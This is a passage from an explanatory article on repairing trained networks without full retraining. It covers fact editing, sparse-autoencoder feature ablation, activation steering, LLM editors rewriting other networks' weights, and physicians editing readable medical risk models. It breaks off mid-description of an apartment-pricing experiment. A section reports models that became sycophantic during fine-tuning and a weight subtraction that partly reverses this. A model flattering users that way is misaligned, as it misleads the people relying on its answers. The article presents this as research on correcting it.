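One possible explanation is that each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough signal for "Paris" from one layer can outweigh "Seattle" from another. The edit would then override the old fact without removing it. That could also explain why related facts do not change to match the edit, though Hase and colleagues did not test this.

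### Tests that supplied part of the answer

Papers on fact editing have reported success rates of around 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six editing methods to correct wrong answers from a model with 7 billion weights, then asked the questions again in the ordinary way. On average, the edited models answered 38.5% correctly.

The older tests gave the model part of the right answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with "Albert", the rest of its answer would probably be wrong too in normal use. The older tests replaced "Albert" with "Wilhelm" before the model predicted the next token, so it could still get most of the answer right and receive credit for each matching token.

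They also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid anything the model would have written next. Edited models often gave the answer repeatedly or added something false. One answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", as intended, and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". When Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8b stop by itself, ROME's success on questions without instructions fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Adding an instruction on how to answer made the model stop at a more sensible point and raised success to 55.6%.

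They then made 1,000 edits one after another, as an owner might over months of maintenance. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8b. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE and GRACE store edits in memory added to the network.

| Method | Older test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
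| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |

GRACE preserved everything else largely because its edits rarely took effect. For the other methods, each new edit disturbed the earlier ones. MEMIT's ability to make many edits in one calculation helped, but no method scored above 30% for 1,000 edits, whatever the batch size.

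The single-edit column is the relevant one for a single small change. In that setting, ROME fixed about two thirds of the wrong answers, and Yang and colleagues found only minor effects on unrelated facts. An engineer could make such an edit, test it and discard it if it failed. The results for 1,000 edits matter if someone intends to keep updating a model this way for years.

More recent work uses stricter tests. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) lets the models write their answers freely and compares results after 1, 10 and 100 successive edits. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, argue that the usual tests for side effects check too few facts. They slightly alter the numerical representations of the model's inputs to test far more cases than any list of questions contains, and find changes that the standard tests miss.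 Penalising such changes during the edit preserved more of the model's knowledge without making the edits less accurate.

### Switching off features

Faults often come from a shortcut the network has learned rather than a wrong fact, so correcting a statement won't fix them. Researchers have to find the internal signals that carry the shortcut. Single neurons are poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

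Sparse autoencoders, which De Santis and colleagues used to find candidate concepts, offer a more readable description of the same signals. They rewrite a signal $x$ inside the main network as a sum of features:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $v_i$, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active it is. The term $b$ is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the signal the autoencoder does not reproduce. There are many more features than numbers in the signal, but training penalises activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Training the autoencoder needs no labels and, unlike building in a concept layer from the start, leaves the main network unchanged. Subtracting $f_i(x)\,v_i$ from the signal switches a feature off.

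Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this kind of editing to remove a shortcut from a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. The classifier used the internal signals of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million weights.

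Their method, SHIFT, begins by estimating how much each feature matters. If $m$ measures the classifier's performance on a biography $x$, switching off feature $i$ changes it by roughly

$$m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x) \approx -f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

A program can calculate the right-hand side for many features at once, without switching them off one by one. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that adds up the slope at several points between the feature's actual value and zero. This left 67 features. They looked at the texts that activated each one and the words it made more likely, then switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession, including one that promoted language associated with women.

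The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a classifier's predictions should match gender about 50% of the time if it ignores gender.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
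| 55 neurons off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edit alone removed most of the shortcut. Further training, still on the same biased biographies, brought the worst group close to the result from balanced data. The shortcut did not return because the features that carried it stayed off. Switching off neurons worked much less well, even though a program with access to the balanced data chose the neurons.

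Retraining the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with the waterbirds, requires examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. SHIFT uses a person's judgement of 67 features instead.

The test favoured the method in some ways. Marks and colleagues had created the shortcut themselves, so they knew that gender was the problem when they judged the features. The classifier also had only one task, so switching off most of its important features could not damage anything else. In a general assistant, the same features might be needed for writing about a woman's life.

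SHIFT also needs autoencoders trained for the specific model, which takes a lot of computing but only has to be done once. The autoencoders in this study left 1% to 15% of the variation in the signals unexplained, and a shortcut in the unexplained part would have no readable feature to switch off.

### Steering towards a concept

Engineers can also turn features up. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a language model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They used 500 concepts in each of several tests on two models from Google's Gemma family. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the user's instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is

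$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

and counts as zero if any rating is zero. A model that writes about the bridge but ignores the user's question therefore gets nothing.

One of the simplest methods, difference in means, averages the model's internal signals over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and adds a multiple of the result while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}})$$

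| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for the concept (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues found that steering models with autoencoder features worked much less well than giving them an ordinary instruction, and less well even than steering with the difference between two averages. With every internal method they used, stronger steering also made the models worse at following instructions.

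Poor labels account for some of this. Language models had labelled the features automatically, and Wu and colleagues note that such labels tend to describe single words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by comparing their activity with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, and a steering strength chosen for each feature, the autoencoders came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it more suitable for research than for products.

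The procedure also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the concepts were ones that the autoencoder represented well. An engineer who has to repair a particular fault cannot choose concepts this way, and good labels for other features will not help if no feature matches the fault.

The AxBench result is compatible with the SHIFT result because SHIFT removed information from a classifier that could not take instructions, while the task in AxBench was to add a topic to the output of models trained to follow instructions. For a language model that accepts prompts, though, an instruction is the obvious first repair to try.

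The same comparison would be useful for commercial tools. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes vLLM-Hook, software for inspecting and steering models whose weights are public. In a hypothetical example, a bank's assistant recommends a rival's product 1% of the time. A developer uploads the faulty answers, and the tool looks for the connections responsible and applies a fix. IBM gives no success rate, and the bank could first try listing its own products in the prompt.

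### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

Some behaviours are too diffuse for either a single fact or a handful of features. Fierro and Roger edit the weights as a whole, using two small fine-tunes of the same model. One induces a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other induces its opposite. With $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ for the resulting weights and $\theta$ for those of the model to be repaired, the edit is

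$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_+ - \theta_-)$$

The subtraction cancels changes that the two fine-tunes share, such as those caused by the style of the training examples. The remainder should mostly concern the behaviour itself, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to remove.

Fierro and Roger applied this subtraction to models that had become more sycophantic while learning another task. It partly reversed the sycophancy and kept the improvement on the task. It also often carried over to new situations better than adding a direction to the model's internal signals did.

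The method needs two short training runs, so it is as much retraining as editing. It also doesn't locate the behaviour in any interpretable part of the network. The engineer has to know what is wrong and produce examples of it.

### Training a network to have fewer connections

Unlike the methods above, OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) changes how the network is trained, so that the finished network is easier to separate into parts. The training forces most weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. Researchers can then remove everything a particular task does not need and study the small circuit that remains.

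One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects that a quotation has opened and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later step copies that information to the place where the quotation ends. Someone who wanted to change this behaviour would know which few connections to look at.

Across a set of simple tasks, the sparse networks' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. However, the sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, for both training and use, as ordinary networks of similar ability. Larger sparse networks had a better balance between ability and readability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than a modern language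 model has.

Sparse training makes little sense as a way to save on retraining, because an owner could retrain an ordinary network of the same ability at least 100 times with the compute needed to train the sparse one once. Smaller circuits should make local edits easier, but the work measures how well people can isolate a circuit and doesn't test how well an edited circuit performs after its task changes.

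## Language models that rewrite another network's weights

ROME computes its edits with a fixed formula, and SHIFT relies on a person to judge features. A general-purpose language model can now diagnose faults in another network and edit its weights directly. Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced this approach, called weight-space programming, in a November 2026 blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. The language model (the editor) receives a network's weights and a description of its task, then writes new values for some or all of the weights. It does not compute gradients or run a training program, although in some experiments it can run code and test its changes.

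### Two repairs

One of the repaired networks drives a car in a physics simulator. It has 171,664 weights and had failed all 256 test attempts. GPT-6 Astra read the weights and changed about 3.5% of them, roughly 6,000, in one reply and without tools. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 attempts.

The other repair was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often got stuck repeating parts of its reasoning. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026). On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, 93% of the model's answers hit the length limit of 32,768 tokens. GPT-6 Astra traced the repetition to a direction in the weights of two layers and corrected it by changing 131,072 of about 800 million weights, or 0.016%. The share of answers hitting the limit fell to 33.1%, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model also followed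 instructions much better.

Before the edit, only about 7% of the answers finished, so accuracy could hardly have been much higher than 7.9%, however good the model was at maths. Takehi and colleagues also conclude that the edit removed an obstacle that hid an existing ability, but could not add a missing one. They also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely got stuck, and found no significant gain. Its mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from a single local fault.

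The successful Qwen repair session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business outlet Инк, and the editor had thousands of practice problems to test its changes on. Salloum and Ali (2026), in *Tree-Ising*, then beat the repair without a language model, using a program that flips individual bits in the stored weights. The program treats the choice of bits as an Ising problem, a standard type of optimisation in which many yes-or-no choices affect one another in pairs.

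| | GPT-6 Astra's edit | Salloum and Ali's edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy | 51.7% | 54.6% |
| Requests to run the model | 50 | 4 |
| Tokens processed by a language model | 89.7 million | 0 |

Salloum and Ali averaged over four answers per problem, which may be why the original edit scores above 48.1% in their results. The costs are not directly comparable, because their program started from the two layers and the correction strength that GPT-6 Astra had already found. The language model's main contribution was therefore the diagnosis, since an ordinary optimiser could write a better edit once the location was known.

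### A steering network on a slower tractor

Timo Oksanen's *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* is the most direct test of whether a language model's edits to another network's weights can replace retraining after a small change. It uses a network with 253 weights that steers a tractor along a path of straight lines and arcs. Every 0.05 seconds, the network receives the path ahead, the wheel angle, the commanded angle and its own last four outputs, and outputs how fast to change the commanded angle.

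Oksanen trained the network with PPO on a simulated tractor whose wheels began to respond 0.2 seconds after a command. On the research tractor it then had to steer, the delay is 0.45 seconds, and the wheels need another 0.75 seconds to turn about two thirds of the way to the commanded angle. The wheelbase is also longer, at 2.42 metres instead of 2. The network keeps commanding more steering because the wheels have not yet responded, so the tractor overshoots and starts to weave. In simulation, it failed on 352 of 512 test paths by straying more than 2 metres from the path.

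The study scores each controller by

$$J = \text{average error in cm} + 200 \times \text{share of failed paths}$$

so lower is better. Two editors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each had 25 attempts to repair the network. After each attempt they received results from 64 simulated paths, but they could not run any code themselves. In a separate test, ten copies of Fable each proposed one repair without any feedback.

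Oksanen compared the repairs with three other approaches. An evolution strategy changes all the weights at random and keeps the new version if it scores better. PPO can continue training the old network or train a new one. Pure pursuit, a classic control law, steers towards a point a fixed distance ahead on the path, and that distance is its only parameter. Oksanen chose 4 metres after trying 12 values.

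| Controller | Simulation used | Score $J$ | Failed paths (of 512) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | None | 190.5 | 352 |
| Fable, no feedback (10 tries) | None | 12.7 to 262.8 | 0 to 501 |
| GPT-6 Astra's repair | 25 evaluations | 7.8 | 0 |
| Fable's repair | 25 evaluations | 9.4 | 1 |
| Evolution strategy (median of 5 runs) | 25 evaluations | 15.4 | 1 to 28 |
| Evolution strategy (median of 5 runs) | 1,000 evaluations | 10.0 | 1 to 9 |
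| Pure pursuit | 12 settings | 7.0 | 0 |
| PPO from scratch | 20 million steps | 3.4 | 0 |
| PPO from the old network | 20 million steps | 2.8 | 0 |

Without feedback, all ten copies of Fable correctly identified the cause of the failures as the delay between a command and the wheels' response. But only two of their repairs removed all the failures, and three made the network worse. A language model can therefore diagnose a fault correctly and still fail to fix it if it can't test its repairs.

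With 25 evaluations, both editors turned a network that failed on most paths into one that worked. Their advantage over random search was modest, since the best of the five short evolution runs scored 9.37, against 9.36 for Fable. Pure pursuit, a readable controller that needed only one number chosen to adapt it to the new tractor, beat both repairs. Its largest error on any path was 38 centimetres, compared with 87 for GPT-6 Astra's repair.

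Ordinary fine-tuning of the old network gave the best result of all. It used more simulation than the editors did, but the gap is smaller than the table suggests. A 60-metre path at 1 metre per second takes 1,200 time steps, so 25 evaluations on 64 paths come to as many as

$$25 \times 64 \times 1{,}200 = 1.92 \text{ million steps}$$

or about a tenth of a PPO run. The editors' replies took 16 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 42 for Fable. JAXtari's object-based PPO agents ran five times as many steps in under 17 minutes, so fine-tuning the steering network might well have been faster than asking a language model. Repairing the network before fine-tuning it did not help either. PPO ended with a higher error when it started from the repaired networks than when it started from the old one.

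The editors may have a clearer advantage when there is no trained network to start from. Both editors wrote a working controller into a network whose weights were all zero, and GPT-6 Astra's controller scored 4.9, better than pure pursuit. The evolution strategy, starting from the same zero weights, failed on every path even with 1,000 evaluations.

Oksanen also tested eight controllers on the real tractor, on a sloping field near Munich. The tractor drove 2.8 kilometres in 51 minutes without anyone intervening. The fine-tuned network had an average error of 12.6 centimetres, pure pursuit 18.5 and Fable's repair 19.8. Fable's controller written from zero had the largest average error, 27.8 centimetres. All eight made their largest errors at the same places and drifted down the slope, so the terrain and the tractor probably account for most of the error. The test shows that edited weights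 can work outside a simulator, but the old network was not tested on the tractor, so the improvement from the repair was measured only in simulation.

Each editor had one session per starting network, and Oksanen developed the instructions during the repair sessions. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often such a repair would succeed on another machine.

### WeightBench

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested weight-space programming on 42 tasks in *WeightBench*. The networks range from controllers with 2,000 weights to language models with 7 billion. The benchmark blocks gradient descent and limits or forbids running the network, so an editor cannot find a solution just by trying many edits.

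A score starts from the share of the possible improvement that the editor achieved, $S^{+}$, and falls with the damage $D$ to other abilities:

$$S \approx S^{+} e^{-2.23\,D}$$

An edit that achieves half the possible improvement but lowers other abilities by 10% scores $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Large edits and heavy computation can lower the score by up to another 19%. The table shows average scores for three of the five models tested.

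| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read what a network does | 0.744 | 0.928 | 0.470 |
| Repair a network | 0.404 | 0.571 | 0.187 |
| Recognise an impossible edit | 0.492 | 0.260 | 0.181 |
| Write a network from zero | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Compress a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.238 |

The stronger models were good at reading small networks and at writing the weights of game-playing networks without running them. Repairs were weaker, particularly on language models, where no editor's fix came close to one fitted by gradient descent. Four of the repair tasks involve a language model stuck in a reasoning loop, similar to the Qwen fault. Claude Opus 5.5 scored above zero on three of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, while the other two models that attempted them scored zero on all four. GPT-6.1-sol did not attempt them, so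 its repair score covers only 9 of the 13 repair tasks.

Some tasks require knowledge that the network never learned, and the editor should refuse them. Others are difficult but possible. All three Claude models scored about 0.5 at telling the two apart, which is what guessing would give, so an owner can't rely on such an editor to notice when the network needs new training instead of an edit.

All these scores are lower bounds, because a run counts as zero if it ends without a valid answer or if the software flags a possible rule violation, and nobody had yet reviewed the flagged runs. These zeros could explain why GPT-6.1-sol scored below chance on the impossible edits. The limits on running the network also make WeightBench harder than the original Qwen repair, where the editor could test its changes, and harder than most real maintenance would be.

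### Calculation and memory

A language model's good scores at reading another network's weights do not show how it reads them. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers, about 125,000 per network, as plain text and asked what the networks had learned to recognise. The model had no tools and could not run the networks.

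The language model calculated from running averages in one network's weights that training had stopped after about three updates. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs, it found that the final layer treated outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 differently from the other six. In the standard label order, those four are vehicles and the rest are animals.

Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs, which left the network's accuracy the same. The model correctly calculated that the vehicle outputs, now 2, 4, 5 and 7, belonged together, but it labelled the outputs from memory, in the standard class order. It labelled the automobile output "deer" and the truck output "horse", and its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

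The language model made a similar mistake with a network trained on satellite images. The network classified 99.57% of its test images correctly, but the language model described it, with 70% confidence, as a classifier of animal photographs. The language model found a feature that responded to green and linked it to the right output, but named that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

Ahmed concludes that the model combined local arithmetic with knowledge of well-known data sets, and finds no evidence that it traced the calculation through the middle layers. The test covered only one model, mostly with a single run per network, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also describes frontier models as reading input layers, consistent with Ahmed's account. Network size seems to matter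 too, since Liu and Yang found in a follow-up study, summarised by Oksanen, that GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably without tools but did worse on networks of 3,457.

This is a particular risk for repairs after a small change. A company's own warehouse or factory won't match a famous data set, and an editor that fills gaps from memory may fill them with the standard arrangement, even though the repair is needed because something differs from it. Ahmed did not test editing, and an editor that can run the network could discover such a mistake.

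### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

The tractor study compared edits with training on one small network. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) makes the same comparison for language models. Skianis and Likas gave four editors 16 examples of a simple task, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. The editors had to change a model with 494 million weights so that it could do the task without examples in its prompt, and they could run the model at most 50 times.

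Most of the editors used the same idea. Examples in a prompt shift the model's internal signals in a fairly constant direction $v$, which researchers call a task vector. The editors measured this shift and wrote it into the weights. In the simplest edits, a unit that the model hardly used becomes a detector for the format of the prompt. If $m$ measures how well the current signal matches that format, with 1 for a full match, the unit adds approximately

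$$m^2\,v \quad \text{when } m > 0$$

A prompt in the right format receives the full shift. Ordinary text with a match of 0.2 receives only 4% of it, so the model's other behaviour should hardly change.

Among runs that finished, each editor averaged between 88.5% and 93.0% on the six tasks. Fine-tuning on the same examples gave 86.5% to 88.2%, and leaving the examples in the prompt gave 89.3%. None of the differences between editing and fine-tuning was statistically reliable. The comparison also favored the editors in two ways. First, it excluded unfinished runs, and training always finishes, whereas 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's 18 runs did not. Its average over all 18 was 80.5%. Second, the editors could use their existing knowledge of the tasks to write extra examples. When Skianis and Likas restricted them to the 16 examples, GPT-6 Astra fell to 81.0%, while Gemini 4 Argon stayed close to fine-tuning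 at 85.8%.

A change of wording exposed a serious weakness:

| Method | Original wording | Question-and-answer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 89.3% | 89% |
| Fine-tuning with a rank-1 update | 88.2% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1's edit | 88.5% | 13% |

The detector responds to one format, so the new skill largely disappears when someone phrases the request differently. In another test, the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that they would score its edit on four wordings. Average accuracy on those four rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on five wordings it had not seen was only 20.9%. Fine-tuned models did about as badly on the unseen wordings, while putting examples in the prompt gave 79.9% accuracy.

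An edit can also target that fragility. In another study that Oksanen summarises, Zhang, Wang and Lin let GPT-6 Astra edit 65 rows of word representations in a robot policy with 3.6 billion weights. The policy's success rate on paraphrased instructions rose from 86.3% to 92.0% in simulation. The model could test its changes in the simulator, and the researchers report no transfer to physical robots.

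Edits that changed fewer weights were usually safer. To look for side effects, Skianis and Likas measured how well each edited model predicted ordinary text. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights made predictions noticeably worse, but 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million did. This measure misses some damage. Gemini 4 Argon's edits lowered accuracy on the five other tasks by an average of 13 percentage points, even though most of the edits left text prediction almost unchanged.

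The editors had the clearest advantage on a larger model with 7 billion weights. For one task, giving the length of a word, Gemini 4 Argon worked out the length of every entry in the model's vocabulary from its spelling and wrote the rule into the weights. The edited model scored 100%, against 52.8% for LoRA. But this edit changed nearly every weight, and a similar attempt on a model with 14 billion weights scored only 16%.

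Skianis and Likas conclude that weight-space programming "adds legibility, not accuracy". It also adds little convenience for a user who can put examples in the prompt, since prompting works equally well and is more reliable on new wordings.

### Training a network to be edited

Standard training does nothing to make a network easy to edit. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) tried to change this for image classifiers. Their method, Edit-Ready Training, includes practice edits during training.

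In each training step, a program pretends that some group of images, such as one species of bird, has to move from class $y$ to class $t$. It finds a direction $d$ in the network's features that separates this group from other images, and makes a temporary change to the final layer. In the simpler of two versions, the new weights are

$$W' = W + \beta\,(e_t - e_y)\,d^{\top}$$

where $e_t$ and $e_y$ pick out the rows of the two classes and $\beta$ is the size of the change. The program checks whether other images of the same group now move to the new class and whether everything else stays put. It then discards the change, but trains the whole network so that such changes would work better.

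The researchers gave editors five to eight images that showed what should change, and 64 whose classification should stay the same. Some requests were to move a group of images to another class, and others were to correct existing errors. The net score is the share of target images classified as requested after the edit, minus the share of other images that the edit disturbed.

| Images and network | Editor | Standard training | Edit-Ready Training |
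|---|---|---|---|
| Average over nine settings | GPT-6 Astra | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Waterbirds, vision transformer | GPT-6 Astra | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Confused classes in Entity-30 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The gains came mostly from settings where standard networks were hard to edit. In the four of nine settings where editing already worked well, preparation made little difference on average. An older method that prepares networks for small gradient steps instead performed almost as well. The averages were 0.71 and 0.68, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

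Edits took a median of about three minutes, but they lowered accuracy on the full test set by 3 to 4 percentage points, however the network had been trained. The language models almost always changed the final layer, which Kirichenko and colleagues could retrain in minutes to correct a shortcut. Ropinski and Kranz compared ways of preparing a network, so their results don't show whether a language model edits it better than a short round of fine-tuning would.

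A network has to be prepared for editing during training, so this method can't help a network already in use unless its owner trains it again. The prepared networks are easier to edit, but they are still opaque.

### Adjustable without being readable

Weight-space programming can repair a network that people cannot read. Until recently, it was reasonable to assume that people had to be able to read a model before they could repair it by hand. The owner of the car controller received about 6,000 new weights that worked, but the network remained opaque. Salloum and Ali's optimiser goes further, since it improved on a repair without producing any explanation.

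An editor can explain its repair in words, but Ahmed's "frog" shows that a confident explanation may be wrong even when the calculation behind it is right. The owner therefore needs a way to check the explanation. Oksanen could check Fable's because control theory gives exact formulas for how a small steering network responds near straight driving. Fable had stated how strongly its controllers would react to each kind of error, and the measured values mostly agreed. No comparable formula exists for a language model's reasoning.

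Skianis and Likas took 47 edits that contained a recognisable part, such as the format detector, and applied that part alone to test whether it explained the edit's success. In 37 cases, it kept at least 90% of the edit's accuracy. In five of the other ten, different changes in the edit were responsible for its success, so a person who read the edit would have misunderstood why it worked. This kind of check makes the edit easier to trust, but it doesn't make the rest of the network any more readable.

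Editors can also make a network more readable. GPT-6 Astra repaired the steering network by adjusting 144 of its 253 weights, which left it dense and hard to follow. Fable set 227 weights to zero and built a new controller from 25 non-zero weights. One part of the controller chooses a wheel angle from the tractor's position and the path ahead, and another turns the wheels to that angle. An engineer could follow this design, but it retains nothing the network learned in its original training.

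If the editor discards the old network anyway, there is little reason to put the new controller into weights. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), a language model writes entries into a lookup table whose keys are pairs of concepts. Coding agents already write policies as programs, and Fable's control law would fit into a few lines of code that the tractor's owner could adjust without a language model. Editing the weights makes more sense when the network has learned something useful that nobody knows how to write down.

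## Whether people find the fault and make the right change

Doctors have found and corrected faults in readable models that predict medical risks. In controlled experiments, however, people who could see how a model worked were sometimes worse at noticing its mistakes.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A rule-based system trained for the same project produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom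 to admit could have denied them that treatment.

According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the researchers then rejected the neural networks because, although they knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, they could not tell what else the networks had learned that might harm patients.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a generalised additive model, or GAM, which adds up one readable curve per input:

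$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \cdots + f_k(x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each curve $f_j$ shows how much each value of one input, such as the patient's age, raises or lowers the score. Their model also included ten terms for pairs of inputs, which people can read as heat maps. Being readable reduced the model's accuracy little or not at all. It ranked a patient who died above one who survived 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the best opaque method they trained alongside it.

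The new model had also learned the asthma pattern, but its asthma term made the lower predicted risk visible, and a doctor would immediately question it. The curves also showed lower predicted risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had missed these two similar problems, which could now be found without waiting for a patient to come to harm.

Suppose that, for a hypothetical patient with asthma, the model's other terms add up to −1, which corresponds to a 27% risk of death. The asthma term subtracts 0.5, which lowers the predicted risk to 18%. A hospital that admits patients above 20% would send this patient home. Setting the asthma term to zero restores the 27% prediction and hardly changes the predictions for patients without asthma. The patient's true risk without intensive care is probably higher still. Someone could redraw the asthma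 term so that it raises the score, but the records don't show how much it should add.

Retraining on the same records would reproduce the fault. Retraining on records of asthma patients who received ordinary care might correct it, but withholding treatment to collect such records would be unethical. Editing the model may therefore be the only acceptable way to fix it.

The asthma pattern is a fault only for some uses of the model. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the unedited model suits a health insurer, which needs to predict what will happen to patients under their usual treatment. It needs repair when a hospital uses it to choose the treatment, which changes the task but not the data.

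### Physicians editing curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for such edits. Users select part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it or make it rise steadily. After each edit, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy and shows what the affected patients have in common. It also keeps a history of edits, and users can undo any of them.

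Two physicians on the research team used it with their colleagues to repair the pneumonia model and another that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. These are some of their edits:

| Model | Pattern in the curve | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Risk drops after age 100 | Keep it level with slightly younger patients |
| Pneumonia | Risk jumps between ages 86 and 87 | Draw a straight line from 81 to 87 |
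| Pneumonia | Asthma lowers risk | Remove the effect of asthma |
| Sepsis | Risk peaks at a body temperature of 96°F | Draw a straight line from 95 to 96.5°F |
| Sepsis | Risk dips between 103 and 104°F | Flatten the dip |
| Sepsis | Risk falls at very low breathing rates | Flatten the curve there |

Some of these edits required medical knowledge that the data do not contain. Breathing faster than normal should only raise the risk of sepsis, so the team also removed some irregularities from that part of the curve. They chose a smaller change than the simplest option, a straight line, because the line would have erased a plateau at moderately raised rates. Those rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who rarely need treatment for sepsis.

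The edit for patients over 100 affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool. It made the model classify two more survivors as likely to die and lowered overall accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

These cases show that experts can find and correct faults in a readable model, but not how reliably they do so. The physicians had helped develop the tool, and nobody counted the faults they missed. Accuracy on old records can't show whether an edit is right when the edit deliberately contradicts those records. Wang and colleagues planned to follow the edited sepsis model in a large hospital, which would be a much better test.

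They also gave the tool to seven data scientists, with a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. In one curve, applicants with almost no debt scored lower than those with a little more, and one of the suggested tasks was to raise their score. The participants disagreed about whether the curve was faulty. Five thought the original pattern made sense, since people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of them raised the score anyway. One argued that other inputs would account for inexperience, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third was unwilling to change it without asking a finance expert, and a fourth kept the trend but smoothed out small bumps.

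### Clear models and missed mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing inside a model helps ordinary people use it. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up a few weighted inputs.

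In the first experiment, the model used either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw only its predictions. Every group saw the same apartments with nearly all the same predictions, so any difference between groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

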